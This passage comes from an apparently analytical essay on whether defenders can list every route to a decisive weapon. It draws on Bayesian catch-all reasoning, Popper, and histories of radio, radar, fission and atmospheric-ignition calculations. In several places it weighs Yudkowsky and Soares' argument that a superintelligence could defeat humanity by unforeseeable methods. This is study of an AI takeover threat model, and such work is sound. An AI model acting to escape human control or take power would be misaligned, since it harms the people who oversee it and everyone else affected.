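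The comparison between theories and weapons has limits, some of which favour the defender. As Chakravartty notes, a new theory must account for the evidence that supported its predecessor, so it usually has to keep the old theory's successful predictions and need not permit what the old theory forbade. Sadi Carnot, who worked out the limit on heat engines in 1824, thought of heat as a fluid. The fluid theory is on Stanford's list of abandoned theories, but engineers still can't beat Carnot's limit. Nuclear physics likewise added a way to make gold without overturning what chemists had found about lead. A new discovery is most likely to overturn a claim of impossibility when the claim goes beyond what people have tested.

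There is also no guarantee that an unknown weapon exists. Children do resemble their parents, so some other theory must be right if pangenesis is wrong. But if every known route to a weapon fails, there may be no route that works.

Other differences make things worse for the defender. People often find new methods by combining things they already understand, without any new theory, and the history of scientific revolutions doesn't show how often this happens. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* describes attempts to extend his argument to unconceived experiments, instruments and methods, which are closer to what a threat model needs. Methods also accumulate, whereas new theories can replace old ones. Quantum theory replaced older accounts of light, but people could still send letters after the telephone was invented. It is also easier to judge which missed methods were serious.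 A lock-picking technique is serious if it opens the lock, even if every locksmith would have dismissed it.

### The catch-all in Bayes' theorem

It may seem that defenders can solve the problem by giving the catch-all a probability and updating it as they learn more. Let *H*<sub>1</sub> to *H*<sub>n</sub> be the listed hypotheses, *C* the catch-all and *E* some new evidence. If exactly one of these hypotheses is true, Bayes' theorem gives

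*P*(*C* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *C*)*P*(*C*) / [*P*(*E* | *C*)*P*(*C*) + Σ *P*(*E* | *H*<sub>i</sub>)*P*(*H*<sub>i</sub>)].

This needs two numbers for the catch-all. *P*(*C*) is its probability before the evidence arrives, which someone has to choose. *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is something not on the list. "Something else" makes no definite prediction, so *P*(*E* | *C*) has no definite value. To calculate it, we would need to know which hypotheses the catch-all covers and how likely each one is, but it covers only hypotheses we haven't listed. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony drew attention to this problem in his essay "Scientific Inference" (1970).

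The mechanic gave the fuel supply 15 per cent and the catch-all 5. Suppose tests rule out his other two suspects, the battery and the starter motor, and give no evidence about the rest. The fuel supply rises to 75 per cent and the catch-all to 25. Then he notices an odd smell, which a fuel fault would cause one time in ten. To update on the smell, he also needs to know how often "something else" would cause it, and he can't get that figure from his list. If it is one time in a hundred, the catch-all falls to about 3 per cent. If it is nine times in ten, the catch-all rises to 75 per cent.

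He can still compare the listed causes with one another, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio between any two of them. Similarly, analysts may be able to say that one known threat is ten times as likely as another without knowing how much danger lies outside the list. Dawid (2017) argues in *Delimiting the Unconceived* that trust in the predictions of any theory, even a well-tested one, depends on a judgement about how limited the alternatives are.

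The calculation for weapons is slightly different, because several routes may work at once, or none may. Suppose defenders think there is a 10 per cent chance that some unlisted route works, regardless of whether any listed route does. If they then show that every listed route fails, the total danger falls, but the 10 per cent doesn't change. To lower it, they need evidence that applies to unlisted routes too, such as a finding that every route needs a rare material that nobody can get. Track records may help defenders choose the initial figure, but it can't be calculated from the list alone.

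### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt that anyone can complete such a list. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods. The claim about knowledge is plausible because anyone who could write out next century's physics in full would already have discovered it.

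This shows that defenders can't have a full description of every future discovery, but they can still make less detailed predictions. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so we can predict that nobody will ever find one. We can also predict that someone will improve batteries, even if we don't know how they will do it. Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under certain conditions.

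His argument also concerns what people can predict about their own future knowledge. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will learn next year, and a superintelligence might similarly predict what human scientists were about to discover. People trying to predict the superintelligence would be more like the pupil. They could still use established laws to rule out some actions, but could not list all its methods in advance.

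Popper's argument doesn't show whether those methods would include a decisive weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares try to predict the outcome of a conflict without predicting the method, so the argument doesn't refute them. It doesn't support them either, because a discovery that nobody can predict may turn out to be harmless.

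## Radio, where one limit failed and another held

The history of radio includes two confident claims that physics ruled something out. In 1901 many scientists doubted that a radio signal could cross the Atlantic, because the Earth was in the way. In 1935 two British scientists calculated that no radio transmitter of the time could disable the crew of a bomber. Both groups had their physics largely correct, but only the second reached the right conclusion.

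### From Maxwell to Marconi

People wanted to send messages across oceans without wires before anyone knew about radio waves. According to Sewall's *Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), James Bowman Lindsay calculated in 1854 that stations in Britain could signal to America this way. Ten years later, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out a theory of light as an electromagnetic wave, which implied that much longer waves of the same kind could exist. Around 1880, his followers were still wondering whether anyone could produce them (Leone and Robotti, 2021).

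David Hughes, a professor in London, was already doing so. In 1879 he noticed that a loose electrical contact made a sound in a telephone receiver whenever he interrupted the current in a coil several feet away. He walked up and down Great Portland Street with the receiver to his ear and could hear signals up to about 500 yards from the transmitter. In February 1880 the president of the Royal Society and two colleagues came to see the experiments. After three hours one of the colleagues, George Stokes, said that ordinary induction, in which a changing current in one circuit produces a current in another, could explain everything. Hughes was so discouraged that he published nothing. He told the story in an 1899 letter to Fahie, printed in *A History of Wireless Telegraphy*.

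Hughes had some evidence against Stokes's explanation. Induction between two coils depends on the angle between them, but the sound stayed the same when he set them at right angles. He still heard it even after he removed the transmitting coil. But he couldn't show that he was hearing waves. Heinrich Hertz did that in the late 1880s by reflecting the waves, refracting them and measuring their length. Fahie thought that Stokes had "kept back the clock" by many years. Stokes did prefer a familiar explanation to a new one, but Hughes also had much left to do, since he could not detect clear signals a mile away.

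The chemist William Crookes had seen Hughes's experiments, and in February 1892 he forecast wireless telegraphy in detail. In *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, he listed three discoveries that were still needed: a simpler way to generate waves of a chosen length, receivers that responded only to certain wavelengths, and a way to aim the waves. He thought all three might arrive any day. The correspondents in his example lived a mile apart.

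Guglielmo Marconi began his experiments in 1895. He connected one side of his spark transmitter to the earth and the other to a tall vertical wire, put a similar wire on the receiver, and eventually sent signals about 100 miles. He also found a way to tune his stations so that nearby ones did not interfere with each other, which was the second item on Crookes's list. In June 1902, Marconi said in *The Progress of Electric Space Telegraphy* that very few people had realised the importance of Maxwell's and Hertz's discoveries, and that even a year earlier many scientists would hardly have foreseen such rapid progress.

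### Did Marconi hear the signal?

On 12 December 1901 Marconi and his assistant George Kemp listened in Newfoundland for a transmitter in Cornwall, about 3,400 km away. They used a telephone receiver, an untuned circuit and an aerial held up by a kite, and both reported hearing the three dots of the Morse letter S. Belrose (2001), in *A radioscientist's reaction to Marconi's first transatlantic wireless experiment*, finds it difficult to believe they could have heard the signal with this equipment. Even at the time, some people thought the two men had mistaken atmospheric crackling for Morse code. An account of a later experiment on the same question, published by the California Historical Radio Society, attributes much of "Marconi's success" to the powerful transmitter.

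The evidence for long-distance radio does not depend on what they heard that day. In February 1902 Marconi sailed to America with a tuned receiver and picked up the same station up to 1,120 km away by day and 2,500 km by night. The ship's officers confirmed that he had received intelligible messages at about 2,500 km (1,551 miles) and the letter S at about 3,370 km (2,095 miles), according to the Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy*, a news report from that March.

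### The horizon

The objection to Marconi's plan was that radio waves could not follow the curve of the Earth if they travelled in straight lines, as light does. From the top of a mast of height *h*, the horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. For a 60-metre mast this is about 28 km, so two such masts have a line of sight between them up to about 55 km apart. Over 3,400 km the Earth bulges about 225 km above the straight line between the two ends, and the masts would have to be more than 230 km high to have a line of sight over it.

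Marconi had some evidence that this argument was too simple. In 1897 he sent signals to an Italian warship whose hull was below the horizon, and in 1899 he sent them between France and England, although the sea rose 1,000 feet above the straight line between the stations. *Marconi's Atlantic Leap* (Bussey, 1999) describes how these results convinced him that the Earth's curve would not be a problem over much greater distances. This was a bold conclusion, because the bulge in the Atlantic is more than 700 times as high.

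Waves do bend a little around obstacles, which is why we can hear someone talking around a corner. Physicists call this diffraction. From 1901 to 1918 leading mathematicians and physicists, including Henri Poincaré and Arnold Sommerfeld, tried to explain Marconi's results in this way. Meyer (2021), in *A note on radio wave propagation*, says that their theories fitted the results in general terms, but that nobody had reliable measurements to test them against until 1911. Louis Austin and Louis Cohen then found that, besides weakening in proportion to distance, signals faded by the factor

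*e*<sup>−0.0015*d*/√*λ*</sup>,

where *d* is the distance and *λ* the wavelength, both in kilometres. The diffraction theories instead gave a factor of roughly *e*<sup>−*cd*/∛*λ*</sup>, with *c* a constant. Suppose an operator makes the wavelength eight times as long. According to the diffraction theories, the signal should then travel twice as far before fading by the same factor. According to the measurements, it travels nearly three times as far.

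In 1918 the British mathematician George Watson solved the diffraction problem much more carefully and found the same mismatch, which ruled out rough approximations as the cause. So the sceptics of 1901 had been broadly right that the waves they were considering could not carry a usable signal across the Atlantic, either by travelling in straight lines or by diffraction.

### The missing layer

The sceptics had left out the upper atmosphere. In 1902 Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside independently suggested that a high layer of air conducts electricity and sends radio waves back towards the ground. If the layer is 90 km up, a wave sent out horizontally returns to the ground a little over 2,100 km away, and a second bounce takes it past Newfoundland.

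On his voyage, Marconi had already found that his signals went more than twice as far at night as by day. The Earth's shape is the same at night, so it could not explain the difference. Heaviside suggested that sunlight might create the charged particles that make the layer conduct, according to EBSCO's *Kennelly and Heaviside Theorize Existence of the Ionosphere*. If so, the layer would change between day and night.

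Balfour Stewart had already proposed a conducting layer in 1882 to explain small daily changes in the Earth's magnetic field. So a physicist checking the horizon argument in 1901 could have read about the layer it left out, but would first have had to think of looking in research on magnetism.

Most academic papers ignored the layer until 1918, although it was popular with people who worked with radio. Watson added it to his equations in 1919 and got results that agreed well with Austin and Cohen's measurements. Direct evidence came on 11 December 1924 from Edward Appleton and his student Miles Barnett, who listened in Oxford to a BBC transmitter in Bournemouth. They reasoned that if some waves came along the ground and others came down from the layer, the two sets would alternately strengthen and weaken each other as the transmitter's wavelength changed. The number of peaks would show how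 much longer the upper path was. If it was longer by *D*, a change from wavelength *λ*<sub>1</sub> to a longer one *λ*<sub>2</sub> would produce

*n* = *D*/*λ*<sub>1</sub> − *D*/*λ*<sub>2</sub>

peaks. For example, if *D* is 95 km, going from 385 to 395 metres gives about six. Appleton and Barnett counted the peaks, calculated *D* and used triangles to put the layer about 90 km up. It is part of what we now call the ionosphere.

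In his Nobel lecture, *The ionosphere*, Appleton (1947) said the early calculations had shown that some helpful factor "had evidently not been taken into account". This is how a closed list assumption fails. The sceptics' calculations were sound but covered only the routes they knew about. Marconi's signals took another route, though he had expected them to succeed for a different, mistaken reason. The sceptics' limit still applies to waves that pass through the ionosphere, which is one reason engineers put television masts on hills.

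### The death ray

In early 1935 H. E. Wimperis, the director of research at the British Air Ministry, asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station near Slough, whether a "death ray" could stop enemy aircraft. Inventors had been offering such rays for years, and the ministry had promised £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards. Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant Arnold Wilkins. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, Watson-Watt disguised it as a problem about warming eight pints of water from 98 to 105 °F at a distance of 5 km. Wilkins guessed that the water represented an airman's blood.

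Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* gives different figures, which we can check. The target is a man 600 metres away, treated as 75 kg of water with one square metre facing the beam. The ray has to warm him by 2 °C in ten minutes.

1. Warming 75 kg of water by 2 °C takes about 630,000 joules. Over ten minutes that is about 1,050 watts, roughly what full sunlight delivers to a square metre.
2. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere. At 600 metres the sphere has an area of about 4.5 million square metres, so the transmitter needs about 4.7 billion watts.
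3. An aerial that concentrates the beam by a factor of about 160 reduces this to 30 million watts.

The BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry radiated 10,000 watts, so the weapon would have needed about 3,000 times as much power. Even this estimate was too low, because it assumed that the man absorbed all the radiation that reached him and that his aircraft stayed in the beam for ten minutes. It also ignored the metal around him, which would have kept most of the radiation out.

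This limit was more reliable than the horizon because the transmitter had to supply the energy that warmed the pilot, whatever path the waves took. To get around it, an inventor would have needed a far more powerful transmitter, a much narrower beam or a way to do harm without heat. The first two depended on technique, which has since improved. In 2014 the US Navy put a laser weapon on a ship. Lasers use light, which is much easier than radio to concentrate on a small spot. So the calculation was a good reason not to expect a radio death ray in the coming war, but it did not rule out that some beam would one day damage an aircraft.

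### Radar

When Wilkins reported his result, he suggested that radio might detect aircraft instead. He remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aeroplanes disturbing their reception. They had written a report about it, according to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*. Watson-Watt told the ministry that the death ray was impracticable and that he was turning to the "still difficult, but less unpromising" problem of detection.

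Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, reconstructs the next calculation. A bomber's metal wings were about 25 metres across, so they would act like an aerial for waves 50 metres long. Wilkins and Watson-Watt assumed the bomber was 6 km up and 6 km away horizontally. For each ampere in the transmitting aerial, the waves would drive about 1.5 thousandths of an ampere through the wings, and the wings would send out weak waves in turn. With the 15 amperes common in broadcasting, and after allowing for losses, the echo at the ground would be about a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which ordinary receivers could pick up.

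An echo of that strength carries about 40 trillion times less power per square metre than a death ray would have needed to deliver, so the same transmitters that were hopeless as weapons were good enough for detection. Watson-Watt worried that the answer might be wrong by a factor of ten, but said that "even that would not be fatal".

On 26 February 1935, two weeks after the first draft of the proposal, a bomber flew back and forth near Daventry while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and an official sat in a field watching a screen. They detected it about 13 km away. The Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft* records that their receiver came from research on the ionosphere. The idea of timing short pulses to measure distance came from the same research. By Easter 1939 Britain had 20 radar stations along its coast.

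The ministry wanted to detect aircraft and was planning giant concrete reflectors to catch the sound of their engines, but it had asked about radio only as a weapon. Anyone who judged the research by that question would have thought it had failed. Several countries developed radar independently in the mid-1930s, so no side had it to itself, and Germany also had working sets when the war began.

### Grades of knowledge and lead times

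In 1880 a wireless message across the Atlantic was in the third grade of knowledge, since people could imagine it but nobody knew how to send one. Sending it by bouncing radio waves off the upper atmosphere was in the fourth grade, because nobody had imagined that. By 1890 Hertz had shown that the waves existed, but a transatlantic message was still in the third grade. By 1900 short-range radio was in use and Marconi had a design for crossing the Atlantic, which suggests the second grade. But a physicist who trusted the horizon argument would have put it in the fifth grade, among things that could work only if the known laws were wrong. People can therefore misjudge the grade when they don't know all the processes involved.

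Hertz produced radio waves 24 years after Maxwell's theory. Radio signals crossed the English Channel 11 years later and reached ships 2,500 km away three years after that. Commercial service across the Atlantic began in 1907, 17 years before physicists confirmed the atmospheric layer that made it possible, so people can use an effect long before they understand it.

Making the equipment caused little of the early delay. Hughes built most of his from simple materials, and he had a working transmitter and receiver about sixteen years before Marconi started. Someone who understood what Hughes had found could have saved much of that time. With radar, the thinking and the first test took a few weeks, but building the stations and making them work took four years, so faster thinking alone would have brought them into service only slightly sooner.

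## Nuclear fission, a known store of energy with no known route

Early in the twentieth century, physicists discovered that atoms hold millions of times more energy than the same weight of any explosive. For more than thirty years, people who expected atomic power could say roughly how much energy there would be, but nobody knew how to release much of it, and sceptics had good reasons to reject every method anyone proposed. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found a process that almost nobody had considered. Less than seven years later, a bomb that used it destroyed Hiroshima.

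### Foreseeing atomic energy

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, although nothing in it burns. The heat came from inside the atoms. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes the decades of speculation that followed. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. The British chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator.

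Soddy also saw what was missing. In 1904, in talks that included the Wilde Lecture in Manchester, he explained that a molecule of an ordinary explosive sets off its neighbours when it breaks up, but a radioactive atom does not.

In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release the energy in atoms by controlling the rate of radioactive decay, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. The bombs go on exploding for days because Wells imagined that they would work by accelerated decay. He correctly predicted atomic bombs but not how they would work, since nobody has ever learned to speed up decay in this way.

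By the 1920s physicists could calculate the energy of nuclear reactions that nobody had produced. Francis Aston had measured the masses of atoms precisely. If the products of a reaction weigh less than the ingredients, Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives how much energy the reaction releases. Aston said in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back.

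The same method works for fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts. Most chemical reactions release only a few electronvolts, and a molecule of TNT releases about 10. Since a TNT molecule weighs almost as much as a uranium atom, fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much energy as nearly 20 kilotons of TNT. Before 1938 nobody knew how to split heavy nuclei, but Badash and colleagues note that the data available by then were good enough to show that splitting them would release energy.

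### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 MeV, far more than the proton had carried. One newspaper predicted the end of tiresome manual labour. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the machine had to put in 100 million MeV for every 17 MeV released, or about six million times as much energy.

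Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, discussed these experiments at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Badash and colleagues quote him from the American press as saying that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Other reports left out the qualification. *Nature*'s account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), calls such hopes "the merest moonshine", although it also predicts that the neutron, discovered the year before, will be a powerful tool for research. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

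With the qualification, Rutherford's remark was true. But he may also have gone further and made a forecast that proved wrong. The notes to Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote a biography in which Rutherford tells the same meeting that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Historians also disagree about whether Rutherford meant his dismissal of nuclear power. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) describes John Jenkin's theory that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played this down to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would succeed until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. But in a public lecture in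 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened "new possibilities" if someone could produce enough of them cheaply. He would hardly have said this if he had wanted to hide the most promising route. A simpler explanation is that he was tired of exaggerated newspaper stories and was talking mainly about proton beams, which still can't power anything.

Many other experts were just as doubtful. Albert Einstein compared bombarding atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. In 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more people learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed.

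### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. He recalled in his *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the problem. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so it would no longer matter that proton beams usually missed.

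Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, it weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so breaking it up should have released energy. But the published mass of helium, one of those pieces, was too low. Beryllium takes energy to break up and can't sustain a chain reaction. He later investigated indium, which didn't work either.

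On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent. In one of its main examples, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and releases a single neutron, which beryllium absorbs before releasing another pair. This reaction would have continued at a steady rate without multiplying. Nobody had observed the paired neutrons it relied on, though a reader of the blog points out that Rutherford had suggested such particles in 1920. An early draft of the patent also mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up. Szilard removed the passage, and Wellerstein doesn't think he expected these elements to split as they do in fission.

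Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. It described neither a bomb nor a working reactor. But Szilard was right that a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed, and others could see this too. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that if someone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set".

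Physicists therefore had no reason to believe that Szilard could make a chain reaction, but his idea was worth testing. He wanted £2,000 to test each of the 92 known elements. The chemist Michael Polanyi thought someone should do the experiment, but Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and Zionist leader, tried and failed to raise the money. Uranium was on the list, so the search might have revealed fission several years early. That might have been a disaster, since Germany would have had more time to build a bomb before the war.

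Szilard had read Wells's novel and worried about what a chain reaction could do, so he gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, made their discovery that same month.

### How scientists missed fission

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it. They fired neutrons at one element after another, and uranium, the heaviest then known, produced several new radioactive substances. Chemical tests suggested that the one they studied most closely was neither uranium nor any element slightly lighter, so they concluded they had probably made a heavier element, although Fermi thought it too early to be sure.

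This inference relied on ruling out alternatives, but the list of alternatives was too short. Later in 1934, the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that Fermi should have compared the substance with all the known elements, and she suggested that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Chemists could have checked this with methods they already used, but Noddack did no experiment herself and hardly anyone took up the idea.

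Her colleagues doubted her idea mainly because, as Badash et al. explain, every nuclear change anyone had observed involved only particles no bigger than a helium nucleus. Between 1935 and 1938, chemists in Berlin and Paris studied as many as sixteen radioactive products of uranium and attributed ten of them to elements heavier than uranium. So one person had published the right answer, but the experts kept choosing among the explanations they already had.

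In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann tried to separate what they thought was radium from the barium they had added to it as a standard step. They couldn't, because the supposed radium was itself barium, an element with little more than half the mass of uranium. They called this conclusion "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics".

Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden. At Christmas she and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out an explanation. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that a neutron could make wobble and stretch until it had a narrow waist. The electric charges at the two ends would then push it apart. They calculated that this would release about 200 MeV, which matched the energy they calculated from the missing mass. Frisch detected the fragments in an experiment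 on 13 January 1939.

### What the experts said in 1939

When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" In California, Robert Oppenheimer first produced a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's screen. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about power and bombs.

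A chain reaction required neutrons from fission, and Frisch at first thought there would be too few, since otherwise the world's uranium deposits would not still exist. Rutherford had argued similarly in 1922, telling a friend that if it were feasible to break up atoms in a dangerous way, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. But this argument covers only arrangements that occur in nature, and people can purify uranium and combine it with other materials in ways that nature doesn't. A chain reaction had also occurred in nature. French scientists found in 1972 that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as a reactor about two billion years ago.

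Fermi, by then in New York, also had doubts. When Szilard asked him through the physicist Isidor Rabi to keep the subject secret, he replied "Nuts!" He told them there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

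Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of their book's online supplement, but they leave out the discovery of fission. This makes Fermi seem to dismiss Szilard's 1933 idea, and they wonder what physical argument he could have had. Fermi was actually guessing, in early 1939, how likely fission was to release neutrons, before anyone had tested it. His guess was too low. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and groups led by Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris found them too. Each fission releases about two and a half neutrons on average.

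Even then, most experts doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. In April he said that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Szilard thought that one type of bomb would be too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat, and Einstein gave a similar warning in his letter to President Roosevelt that August. In Britain, Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb impossible, and Winston Churchill's friend Frederick Lindemann was sceptical. Others made the opposite mistake, including William Laurence, who wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide.

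### Frisch and Peierls

By early 1940 Britain was close to abandoning its uranium research. Frisch had moved to Birmingham, where he and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, considered what would happen if someone managed to separate uranium-235. Earlier estimates had suggested that a bomb would need tons of uranium, but the two calculated that a few kilograms of the pure isotope would be enough.

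This estimate changed official opinion in Britain and later helped to revive a slow American project. The sceptics had been right that a lump of natural uranium would not explode, but this was little evidence of whether pure uranium-235 would. Separating the isotope was still extremely difficult, but a country that built a large enough factory might separate a few kilograms during the war.

Peierls had come close to this question in June 1939, when he wrote a paper on how much material a chain reaction needs. The subject was delicate, so he hesitated to publish, but he went ahead because he thought that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate enough uranium-235. Within a year he was helping to persuade the government that separating enough was possible.

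### Why the energy limit did not protect anyone

The death-ray calculation of 1935 was reassuring because it showed that no transmitter of the time could supply enough energy. Calculations for atoms showed more than enough energy, and people had known this for decades. By Einstein's equation, a kilogram of any material could release at most the energy of about 21,000 kilotons of TNT. Fission releases less than a thousandth of this, which is still enough to destroy a city.

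People who felt safe relied on the fact that no one knew how to release the energy. The American physicist Robert Millikan, for example, thought that the creator had made the world foolproof. He also argued on scientific grounds that the elements that could release energy by breaking up made up less than 1 per cent of all matter. But a bomb needs very little material, and even a small fraction of the earth's crust is a huge amount.

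In such a case, a single new process can make the energy available, so the failure of everything tried so far is weak reassurance. Before December 1938, a fission bomb was in the third grade of knowledge, because people could imagine an atomic bomb but nobody knew how to make one. By the summer of 1940 it had moved to the second, since physicists could explain how it would work, though nobody had built it.

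A large store of energy doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to use it. Radium never became an explosive, and no one built the "hafnium bomb", a later proposal to release energy stored in nuclei. The early fear that a single explosion might spread through all matter was also mistaken, although physicists on the bomb project had to consider whether one might spread through the atmosphere. Still, the known energy was a good reason to keep looking for routes and to take a new one seriously as soon as it appeared.

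### From fission to the bomb

The first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, came just over six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Little of that time was needed for thinking. Meitner and Frisch explained fission within days, and Szilard had already been working on chain reactions for five years. The longest avoidable delay was probably the year or so before Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235.

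The first experiments were quick too. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent the radium he needed to look for neutrons, and the work then took an afternoon. A reactor took much longer, because Fermi's team needed graphite and uranium purer than anyone had produced and had to build dozens of trial assemblies. One of these assemblies sustained a chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In AIP's *Leo Szilard recalled*, Szilard says he told Fermi that the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

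Producing the material for the bombs took most of the money and labour. The United States built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, another element that fissions easily. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to these two sites, and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Someone who had understood all the physics in December 1938 could have saved a year or two, but would still have needed the factories, which took about two and a half years to build and to produce enough material.

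The knowledge spread quickly. Szilard asked physicists in several countries not to publish their results on neutrons, but Joliot's group refused. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fermi lost the argument about secrecy, but according to Szilard the head of Fermi's department decided to publish everything, and the papers appeared in April 1939. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within a week German officials had met and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted to fission when the war began, but it never built a working reactor.

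## Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo, two calculations before a test

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb correctly calculated that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. Twelve years later, scientists at Los Alamos underestimated the power of a new hydrogen bomb by a factor of about two and a half, and people downwind suffered as a result.

### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, a small group around Robert Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger fusion explosion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they are extremely hot. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Edward Teller noticed that any such bomb would produce higher temperatures than had ever occurred on Earth. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse, they might heat the surrounding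 air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread across the world. The same might happen to the hydrogen in the sea.

Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The group did more calculations and concluded that the apparent danger had come from Teller's very cautious assumptions. Hans Bethe, another member, recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Teller "was very quickly convinced". Teller still asked a colleague, Emil Konopinski, to work out the problem in detail.

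By the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, the idea had become a joke. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. This annoyed General Groves, who ran the project, though he later decided it had calmed people's nerves.

### The safety factor

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the test, and it may differ from the wartime calculations. Their method was to compare gains and losses of energy. A damp log goes out if it loses heat faster than burning supplies it, and the same is true of a ball of fusing air. They defined the safety factor as

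*S* = energy lost as radiation / energy produced by fusion,

with both measured over the same time. If *S* is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes without heating anything nearby.

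To calculate the gains, the three physicists needed to know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. They therefore chose assumptions that would make ignition seem more likely. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, that each reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the most they thought could help sustain the fire, and that all this energy would stay where it was produced. They also checked other reactions, including some that might occur in clouds of steam over a heated ocean, and found them less dangerous.

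Even so, the losses were always greater than the gains. At lower temperatures they were thousands of times greater. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). The true margin is wider. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei react at most about half as readily as the report assumed, which alone would raise the lowest value to more than 3.

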